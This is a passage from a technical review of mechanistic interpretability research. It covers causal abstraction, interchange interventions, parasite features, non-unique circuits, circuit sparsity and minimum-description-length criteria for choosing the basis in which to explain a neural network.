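In a smaller example from Geiger and colleagues, a system computes $D_1$, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and $D_2$, which is the final answer computed in one step from all four objects. The output copies $D_2$ and ignores $D_1$. We can define $B_1 = D_1$ and let $B_2$ be 1 if $D_1 = D_2$ and 0 otherwise. On square, square, circle, moon, the system has $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$, so $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, as the algorithm requires. If we set $B_2$ to 1 and translate back to $D_1$ and $D_2$, $D_2$ becomes 1 and the output changes to yes, which is also correct. Every other patch of this kind also gives the correct output, although the system never separately computes whether the second pair matches and never uses $D_1$.

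To test whether such maps can be found in practice, as well as proved to exist, Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps, built from invertible neural networks, on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. For the task, indirect object identification, the algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB ("A and B... A gave it to B") or ABBA. The maps reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though less accurately than with the same models before training.

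The trained maps did not always reach a high IIA. On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm whose intermediate variable is a full copy of the first object. IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were too small. Still, because IIA can be perfect even on a random network, we can't conclude much from a high IIA without knowing what kind of map produced it.

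### Could the simplest map win?

In the same experiments, Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to get the task right at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect IIA throughout, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, roughly tracking the model's own performance. A trained network therefore differs from a random one in how simple a map can be and still work. This might mean that the right basis is the one that the simplest successful map leads to.

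This is decent evidence that training built something that simple maps can find, but it isn't yet a rule for choosing a basis. Researchers still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. If a rotation scores 93% and a two-layer map scores 99%, the theory gives no basis for preferring either. Researchers had the same disagreement over probes, the classifiers they train to read a property out of activations, because a powerful probe can learn the property by itself. Some wanted to control for how much a probe can memorise, and others to count the bits needed to describe it. By Sutter and colleagues' account, the question was never settled. Sutter and colleagues lean towards a linear explanation of their results but admit that they can't justify this formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may supply part of the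 solution.

A preference for simple maps also builds in an assumption about how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its length to store the symbol's position. No rotation can separate the two, so a rule that allowed only rotations would reject the right description. In 2025 they knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map. Even if there are none, we would have to establish that by other means, because IIA can't settle the question when its result depends on which maps we allow.

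### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps blocks the proof above, but researchers had already found a problem with linear patching. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an effect they called an interpretability illusion. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is −3 or 3 depending on some property of the input, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate can change the output, but it is 0 on every normal input. The base is (−3, 0) and the source is (3, 0), so they differ by (6, 0). If we patch only the diagonal direction, we add the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal, (3, 3), to the base and get (0, 3). The output changes, so the diagonal seems to carry the property. But the network ignores the coordinate that carries it, and the output changed only because the patch made the second coordinate nonzero.

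Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a patch isn't necessarily misleading just because part of it has no effect on later layers. Suppose the network represents the property along the diagonal, as (−3, −3) or (3, 3), and later layers use only the second coordinate. The diagonal is a fair description of what the network stores, even though changing the first coordinate has no effect. They also pointed out that explanations found with DAS still let researchers predict and control behaviour. Both sides had a point, and one can distinguish their cases by checking whether the coordinate that drives the output already varies with the property on normal inputs, as it does in Wu and colleagues' case.

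*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of the problem, in which neither coordinate has to be ignored or dormant. Suppose the first coordinate records the gender of a sentence's subject and the second controls whether the next verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive). "The man" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1). Patching the component along the diagonal from "the woman" into "the man" gives (0, 2), and the model now predicts a plural verb. A researcher could conclude that the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects, which no competent model of English does. Sutter and colleagues call a spurious unit like this diagonal a parasite feature.

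In this example, patching a single rotated direction can move the second coordinate by at most half the gap in the first. A general linear map removes this limit because it can stretch one coordinate relative to the other. Sutter and colleagues proved that if one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, some invertible linear map will make the model appear to connect the two. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

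They then found parasite features in real models by using a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In Pythia 1B, such a map made subject gender appear to control verb number. That claim is too implausible to mislead anyone, but a case involving two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B is more worrying. An earlier benchmark had proposed a variable for carrying the 1. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1, so patching in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map made the patches work.

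Sutter and colleagues give two reasons to think that the map had not found the variable the model uses. First, they moved activations to points across the map's two-dimensional subspace and found that the direction separating carry from no-carry inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two corresponding directions lined up. Second, when they ablated the whole subspace, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, close to the 99.12% average after ablating random two-dimensional subspaces. Other parts of a model can compensate for an ablation, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The model may also have a carry variable somewhere else, or store one non-linearly. Still, a successful patch needs an accompanying ablation, because a subspace can control the answer even when the model hardly needs it, as in this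 case.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

The results so far concern maps that are too flexible, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many explanations even when the units are plain neurons. They trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", so we can ask which one the network uses and where.

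They used two methods, one starting with circuits and the other with algorithms. In the first, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. In the second, they took two candidate formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate values with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

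The network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. After filtering out redundant mappings, the search that started from algorithms found 159 perfect ones, including some for each of the two formulas. So neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

The larger number is weaker evidence than it appears, because part of it comes from checking the labels only against values that occur on ordinary inputs. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two of these differ only at the last neuron, which computes "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other, where P and Q are the neurons feeding into it. Those gates give different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, and under these labels no input produces that combination. An intervention that forced both to 0 might tell the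 interpretations apart. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because they had passed every interchange intervention. Still, the causal test ruled out most of the candidates in the network with the 24 interpretations, where only four of 56 XOR formulas had a perfect mapping.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks of different widths, with different random seeds:

| Search | Median count, 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median count, 5 neurons per hidden layer |
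|---|---|---|
| From circuits | 38 interpretations | 910,000 interpretations |
| From algorithms | 8 mappings | 3,700 mappings |

These medians leave out networks where a search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are too low because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network.

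Training one network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the counts, presumably because each gate had less spare capacity. The drop was statistically significant up to four gates, and the counts changed little beyond that. Preferring sparser circuits also left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues doubt that sparsity should decide between explanations anyway, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

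### From toy networks to large ones

The toy results suggest that scaling up from a network with six hidden neurons to a language model would have two opposing effects. Much greater width should add explanations, but learning far more tasks might remove some. Nobody can extrapolate from the count of 910,000 to a number for a model with billions of parameters. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but argue that anyone who thinks so needs to show why.

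They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a narrow section with three neurons per layer. The narrow section contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least as many. A larger network trained on real images can therefore have many circuits, although these were found in a section as small as the toy networks.

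Results on language models are more direct. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude from their copying circuits that non-uniqueness persists in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, though they leave open whether it also affects circuits made of learned features instead of the model's own components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined pretrained models from three families, testing every subset of the groups of neurons that a causal demonstration would report as responsible for an answer. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This suggests that non-uniqueness varies between behaviours and that researchers can measure it instead of assuming it. In the same experiments, zero ablation and patching disagreed completely about the same neurons, so the number of alternatives will also depend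 on the intervention.

Two circuits can pass the same test without being equivalent. The alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), for example, were not functionally interchangeable. If two explanations behave differently somewhere, a further experiment can separate them, and the only problem is that the standard tests don't include it.

### How to respond

Allowing only linear maps rules out the worst cases but not parasite features, so one response is to restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector. This limit should make it harder for a small difference between inputs to have a large effect on the output, though it would not have prevented the rotation in the gender example.

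Geiger and colleagues, working within causal abstraction, compare the theorem to an old argument associated with the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that under a loose enough definition almost any physical object implements almost any computation. They accept the conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation, because even a contrived map gives real control over the system. But such a map may not give a good explanation. People want an explanation to cover inputs they haven't tested and behaviour after further training, and a map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help with either. Geiger and colleagues would therefore choose which maps to admit by how well they support generalisation and prediction, and they expect that choice to differ between kinds of systems and tasks.

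An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. A non-linear map trained for indirect object identification on one set of names had low IIA on another, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. Testing on new names takes little work and would have revealed this problem without any theory of complexity. Testing on new inputs isn't a complete answer, because the maps in the main experiments also had high IIA on new sentences when the names were familiar. The result depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs, and the researcher has to decide that.

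Another response is to set a stricter standard for explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that full causal abstraction requires the algorithm to account for every state of the network, whereas IIA lets a researcher leave most of the network out. A stricter standard would require a causal justification for each omission. It could also use interventions with values that no input produces, which Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. VPD's ablation test applies this sort of standard to weights. But a network never had to behave sensibly under such interventions, so even a correct explanation may fail these tests.

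*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) attributes part of the problem to using low-level components as the variables of an explanation. When several components can each produce the same effect, we have no good way to say which one is the cause. The paper suggests using causally closed descriptions, whose own variables are enough to predict what the system does next. On this view, ten redundant neurons would count as one variable that each of them carries, and many of the rival circuits in a small network might be the same explanation. This wouldn't help us choose between rival algorithms, because their intermediate variables actually differ.

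### Is there one true decomposition?

The remaining response is to stop assuming that only one basis is correct. Many researchers write as though a network has one correct set of parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) quotes one review that describes the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features" and another that uses the phrase "carving neural networks at their joints". Bushnaq and colleagues' search for ground-truth mechanisms belongs to the same tradition.

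Williams and colleagues think this assumption is unexamined and probably wrong. In biology, one researcher can treat a nerve cell's firing as a basic step, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and neither is more real. They apply the same reasoning to feature splitting, where a larger SAE dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones. This is a problem if there is one true list of features. Otherwise, a coarse list and a fine list may both be right, and the better one depends on whether the aim is to control a model, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

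This is convincing about levels of detail, but not all rival explanations differ in that way. Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour, the goal and the way of simplifying, and still found explanations that disagreed about which gates the network computes. "A or B, but not both" isn't a coarser version of "A without B, or B without A". A pluralist can answer that physicists also accept rival formulations. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues make this comparison themselves, and leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable or even necessary.

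The comparison holds only if the rivals agree on every prediction. Parasite features failed an ablation, a map trained on some names failed on others, and some alternative circuits were not interchangeable. In those cases there was a fact to find, and researchers found it by running more causal tests. Pluralism is a reasonable view of the rivals that remain after such tests, but it is a poor reason to stop testing while two explanations still predict different things.

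## Is the basis with the smallest circuit the right one?

When several bases pass the same causal tests, researchers often prefer the one that uses the fewest units. This preference depends on the assumption, which Bushnaq and colleagues state explicitly, that a typical network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. If so, most units that match the mechanisms will be inactive on any given input, unlike units that each combine parts of several mechanisms.

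Suppose only one of an MLP's 100 neurons is active on some input, with the value 1, and later layers read only that neuron. That neuron is then a perfect circuit. If we describe the same vector in randomly rotated coordinates, the 1 spreads over all 100 coordinates, with a typical magnitude of about 0.1 each. Even taking the largest first, we need about 44 coordinates to reach a faithfulness of 0.9. The network computes the same thing either way, so the smaller circuit is a reason to think the neuron basis fits this computation better.

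Researchers use "sparsity" for two measures. L0 is the average number of units active on an input, whether or not they affect the behaviour under study. Circuit size is the number of units that one behaviour needs. Neuron activations in a gated MLP are almost never exactly zero, so their L0 is close to the total number of neurons, but a circuit made of these neurons can still be small. A low L0 doesn't by itself show that a basis is the right one, since the lookup table that VPD's ablation test rules out uses only one component per input.

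### Comparing sizes fairly

A circuit can be made smaller by accepting lower faithfulness or completeness, so its size is informative only when reported with both. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares circuits for indirect object identification in two models, one trained in the standard way and one trained adversarially to make it robust. At 70% faithfulness the standard model had the smaller circuit, and at 80% to 85% the two tied. At 90% the standard model needed 4,000 edges and the robust one 1,000, and at 95% they needed 16,000 and 2,000. A test at a single threshold could therefore have favored either model or neither. The paper compares two models rather than two bases of one model, but a comparison of bases can also depend on the threshold.

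The search for a circuit can also miss the smallest one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with three units whose outputs are combined by XOR. The second and third always have the same value, so they cancel, and the first unit alone gives the right answer. But removing either the second or the third alone breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one unit at a time stops at three units. A reported size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and it depends on the search as well as the basis. The choice of search matters most for small circuits. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), several ways of ranking transcoder features gave different results for small circuits but similar results once circuits had about 400 features.

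### Neurons against SAE features

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features over a range of circuit sizes. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence in which the verb has to agree with its subject:

| Position of the verb | Example | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the subject | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
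| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

For each kind they had 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs. Each pair was a sentence and a copy with the subject switched between singular and plural. They estimated each unit's effect on the training pairs, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and set all the others to their averages. Then they measured faithfulness and completeness on the test pairs. They did this for neurons, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, and for SAE features of the last three. They counted a neuron separately at each token position.

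Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, which closed most of the size gap with SAE features. The SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller, but the rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed how they scored the units.

Patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time to score them would take too long. A common shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effect of patching each unit instead. It multiplies the gradient, which measures how fast the output measure $m$ changes as the unit's value $v$ changes, by the difference in $v$ between the two sentences.

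The estimate is poor when the effect isn't a straight line. Suppose $v$ is 0 on one sentence and 2 on the other, and $m = \text{ReLU}(v - 1)$. Changing $v$ from 0 to 2 raises $m$ by 1. But the gradient is 1 at $v = 2$, which gives an estimate of 2, and 0 at $v = 0$, which gives an estimate of 0. Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient at $n$ points between the two values:

$$\text{score} = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v = v_i}$$

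In the example, the average gradient is 0.5 and $\Delta v$ is 2, which gives the correct score of 1. However, every point needs another backward pass through the network. Arora and colleagues used 10 points, and they describe the method as noisy in deep models.

Their alternative, relevance patching (RelP), needs one backward pass. It treats the network as nearly linear around the current input by holding three quantities fixed while it computes gradients: the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation step, and the part of the activation function that controls how much of a value passes through. A gated neuron is still a product of two values that both depend on the input. Doubling the input quadruples this product, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives twice the neuron's actual value. RelP therefore halves the gradient there, which makes the scores in each layer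 add up to the right total. Arora and colleagues used this simplified network only to choose units, and tested the circuits on the original model.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from attribution patching and RelP with the results of actual patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage over integrated gradients is less general. The two methods found about equally faithful circuits of SAE features in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. In Llama, RelP's advantage was small or absent for SAE features and larger for neurons.

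With RelP, about 200 neurons matched SAE features, with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 neurons at each token position. Neurons also did well when the scoring used single sentences instead of pairs, and they were competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. Neurons therefore did worse in earlier tests largely because those tests used the wrong vector and scored the units badly. Since a better scoring method removed the SAE features' lead, another could restore it.

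The result covers a narrow behaviour. Sentences of the same kind follow one template, so the subject is always in the same place, and the measure covers only the choice between two verb forms. A circuit for agreement in ordinary prose might be much larger. The 200 neurons also aren't a complete explanation, because a circuit includes the connections, or edges, between its units. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

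Shabalin and Piotrowski tested sparsity without choosing a behaviour first. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP on each input. In Gemma 3 4B this worked badly until they trained a linear map to correct the pruned output. The model's predictions were then closer to the original's than when transcoders replaced the MLPs, but the MLP outputs were much less accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because they trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn only to match the MLP's output.

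### What counts as one unit

Circuit sizes are harder to compare when the circuits are made of different kinds of units. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD's subcomponents with features from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. A per-layer feature adds to the output of one MLP, while a cross-layer feature can add to the outputs of several.

They measured how much the loss rose when they replaced all four MLPs of their small model, and counted the active parts in three ways:

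- **Active units per module.** This is the plain count of features in each transcoder or subcomponents in each weight matrix.
- **Active units per MLP output.** This allows for the two matrices in each MLP, and for cross-layer features that act on several layers.
- **Active parameters.** This counts all the numbers that make up the active units.

The third count can differ a lot from the first. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions and its MLPs have 3,072 neurons. A per-layer transcoder feature has one vector for reading and one for writing, for a total of 1,536 numbers. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP reads from one of these spaces and writes to the other, so it has 3,840 numbers. A cross-layer feature that starts in the first layer and writes to all four also has 3,840. Ten active subcomponents therefore contain as many numbers as 25 per-layer features.

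On all three counts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts. But this lead depended on how the methods were trained. VPD learns to preserve the model's final predictions, while the transcoders had learned to reproduce each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on final predictions as well, VPD's lead disappeared. The case for VPD therefore depends less on sparsity than on how steady it is when its inputs contain errors from earlier layers.

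### Networks built to be sparse

Nobody knows the right units of an ordinary language model, so researchers can't check whether a small circuit uses them. One response is to train networks that have to compute sparsely. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

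They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the same target loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in such models can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

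Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and they spent about a researcher-day checking each of three circuits by hand. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, supports that caution. Drori trained similar models on short stories and also found that the sparse ones usually had smaller circuits. But the same search could find circuits for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when" instead of predicting "he" or "she" as usual. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. The search therefore favours real behaviour, but it can still find a very small circuit for something the model never learned to do.

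Even on real tasks, the circuits sometimes worked differently from the model. In one circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. This still worked because the circuit had kept only nodes that respond to names. Drori also ran the search 100 times on sentences with two people of opposite genders, where the model had to choose the pronoun for the first person. Many of the circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. These circuits had apparently learned to pick the opposite of the second person's gender.

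Normalisation can make circuits look smaller than they should. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual-stream vector, and the final normalisation step scales it back up, so the remaining contributions have more effect than they did in the full model. When Drori fixed the scaling factor at its original value, the circuits became much larger. Drori had also used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues used, might have been more faithful. We therefore can't assume that the original circuits have the same failures, but the failures show what can happen when researchers search for the smallest circuit with a low loss.

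*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports that a circuit with 10 edges can exactly match the model's output on one input while computing a very different function from the model's. Adding edges can make the circuit match the model better overall but worse on that input.

A commenter on Drori's post suspected, but hadn't checked, that the recent work on neurons has a similar problem, because anyone who can ablate many nodes can choose ones whose effects cancel. The risk is probably smaller for Arora and colleagues' circuits, because they took the units with the highest estimated effects instead of searching for the set that scored best, and their circuits also passed the completeness test. Ablating the other neurons randomly or adversarially would test this more directly.

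Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina's *Sparse Transformer* (2026) is a five-layer model of children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire at a time, so each MLP output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. The neurons were also much easier to interpret. A language model given a description of a neuron could tell which texts activated it 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

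Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of these MLPs to see whether they would find the known vectors, giving both methods the correct dictionary size and number of active units. They matched each true output vector to the most similar learned one and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Every output was a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, exactly as the SAE assumes, yet the SAE missed most of those vectors. So two equally sparse dictionaries can differ greatly in how close they are to the network's own units.

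The transcoder benefits from having the same mathematical form as this MLP, but it stayed well ahead when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active units or the rule for choosing them. It probably succeeds because it has to predict the MLP's output from its input, which rules out many combinations of directions that merely add up to the right vector.

A small circuit of neurons doesn't prove that single neurons are the right units. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the same sparse network. Each original neuron's activity was mostly concentrated in about 20 of the new neurons, and each new neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones. A behaviour that used ten of the original neurons might therefore need a circuit of up to 200 neurons in the imitation, which is still small for a language model. These numbers depend on the eightfold compression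 and may not apply to Llama, but a circuit of 200 neurons could still reflect a smaller set of features spread across them.

### When fewer active units are worse

An SAE's L0 is partly the researcher's choice. Many papers plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat a dictionary as better if its error is lower at the same L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that this comparison can favour the wrong dictionary.

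Suppose there are two features, A and B, along perpendicular directions, and B never occurs without A. Half the inputs are (1, 0), which is A alone, and half are (1, 1), which is both. The correct dictionary has one unit for A and one for B. If only one unit can be active at a time, this dictionary reconstructs (1, 0) perfectly but misses one of the two features in (1, 1), so the average squared error is 0.5. A dictionary with one unit for A and one for "A and B together" has no error. Training will therefore favor the second dictionary, although it has no unit for B.

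Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with artificial data made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features, but one with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures in every unit. The second SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features restricted to the same L0. They also proved that when L0 is too low, training moves an SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. When features tend not to occur together, the mixing is negative, so a unit for French poetry might include a small negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature.

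Setting L0 too high also produced mixed units, but many other units were still correct, and the mistake was easier to recover from. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while one whose L0 started at 2 and was raised kept many wrong ones. At least in this setting, making a dictionary as sparse as possible is riskier than leaving it slightly too dense.

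In a real language model the correct L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between the dictionary's directions, since units that mix the same features will point in similar directions. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it began to rise sharply when L0 fell below about 200, which was also roughly where small sets of units were best at classifying text. This method is better for ruling out values that are much too low than for finding the exact best value, because the average sometimes hardly changes over a wide range of L0. There may not be a single correct value, since one L0 can be too high for some units and too low for others.

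A fixed limit on the number of active units can also switch off units that should be active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies SAEs that keep only a set number of the highest-scoring features on each input. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning can turn a feature off because other features score slightly higher, even though the evidence for that feature is still there.

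Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that public SAEs often have an L0 below 100, even for large models, and concluded that most are too sparse. This matters for the tie between neurons and SAE features because Arora and colleagues used published SAEs. An SAE with a better L0 would have more active units on each input, but a single behaviour might need fewer of them if each unit mixed fewer features.

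## Is the basis with the shortest description the right one?

L0 doesn't measure the size of the dictionary, so a researcher can keep lowering it by adding more specialised units, until every input has a unit of its own. Description length includes the extra bits that a larger dictionary requires. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best account of the data is the one that takes the fewest bits to state, counting the bits for anything a reader needs to recover the data from it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied this principle to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*.

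### Counting the bits

Suppose we want to send a network's activations to someone else. With an SAE, we can use a two-part code. One part lists, for each activation vector, which features are active and how strongly. The other part is the dictionary, which the recipient needs to turn those lists back into vectors. We send the dictionary only once, so with enough data its cost per vector becomes tiny, and Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out. They give an approximate upper bound for the rest:

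$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here $B$ is the number of bits used to record each feature's strength, and $D$ is the number of features in the dictionary. Naming one feature out of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so a dictionary of eight features takes 3 bits per feature named.

They applied this to a published SAE for GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, and compared it with two extremes. The table uses 7 bits for each strength or entry, as they did:

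| Code for one token's activation vector | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 features, 65 active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible vector | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The last row differs from the published figure of 13,993. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training text came in sequences of 128, so there are $50{,}257^{128}$ possible sequences, and naming one takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues multiplied this by 7, although their formula adds the two terms. When a reader queried the number in the comments on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, the reply confirmed the multiplication and noted that even 1,999 bits exceeds the SAE's 1,405. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest code, but the sparse extreme now has a shorter code than the raw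 activations.

A bigger problem is that the last row allows for every sequence that could exist. Suppose the data contain a billion tokens, and a dictionary has one feature for each. Naming a feature takes about 30 bits and giving its strength takes 7 more, so the code takes about 37 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE's. This dictionary is just a copy of the data, but its description is longer than the SAE's only if we also count the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. Those come to 5,376 per token, compared with about 0.13 for the SAE's dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these bits out. The omission makes a negligible difference for an ordinary SAE, but we have to count these bits to rule out a lookup table.

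The comparison with raw activations isn't quite fair either, as they acknowledge, because the SAE loses information, leaving 7% of the variance in the activations unexplained. If each raw entry followed a bell curve, rounding it to one of eight well-chosen levels would take 3 bits and lose about 3.5% of the variance. The raw code would then take 2,304 bits, which is still longer than the SAE's code, but by much less than before.

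Ayonrinde and colleagues propose fixing an error tolerance first so that SAEs can be compared fairly. A researcher trains SAEs with different widths and L0 values that all meet the tolerance, rounds the feature strengths as coarsely as it allows, and picks the SAE with the shortest code. They tried this on images of handwritten digits. SAEs with few features and a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while very wide ones with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest code was in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

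Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, but this result is weak evidence about mechanisms because the SAEs described the images themselves rather than a network's computation. The result may also depend on the tolerance. A commenter asked whether one SAE could have the shorter code at a loose tolerance and another at a strict one. The reply was that this probably happens when every feature's strength gets the same precision, though nobody had tested it carefully.

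### When should one feature become several?

Feature splitting shows that the sparsest basis may not have the shortest description. Some splits are useful, such as dividing mathematical terminology by branch of mathematics, but the dozens of features that one early SAE learned for the letter P in different contexts are less useful.

Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a case with two properties, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has a unit for A and a unit for B, and uses both when both properties are present. A split dictionary has three units, for A alone, B alone and both together. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but the split one has the lower L0 if A and B ever occur together.

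To find the description length, they use the entropy of each unit, which is the average number of bits that an ideal code needs to report whether it is active:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. The first dictionary needs $2H(0.1) = 0.938$ bits per input. In the split dictionary, A alone and B alone each occur on 9% of inputs and the pair on 1%, so it needs $2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954$ bits. Splitting lowers L0 but lengthens the description. If A and B still occur on 10% of inputs each, but occur together on 9%, the split dictionary needs only $2H(0.01) + H(0.09) = 0.598$ bits, so splitting both lowers L0 and shortens the description.

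| Case | Units | L0 | Bits, each unit coded separately | Bits, joint code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| A and B independent | A alone, B alone, both | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| Together on 9% of inputs | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.595 |
| Together on 9% of inputs | A alone, B alone, both | 0.11 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
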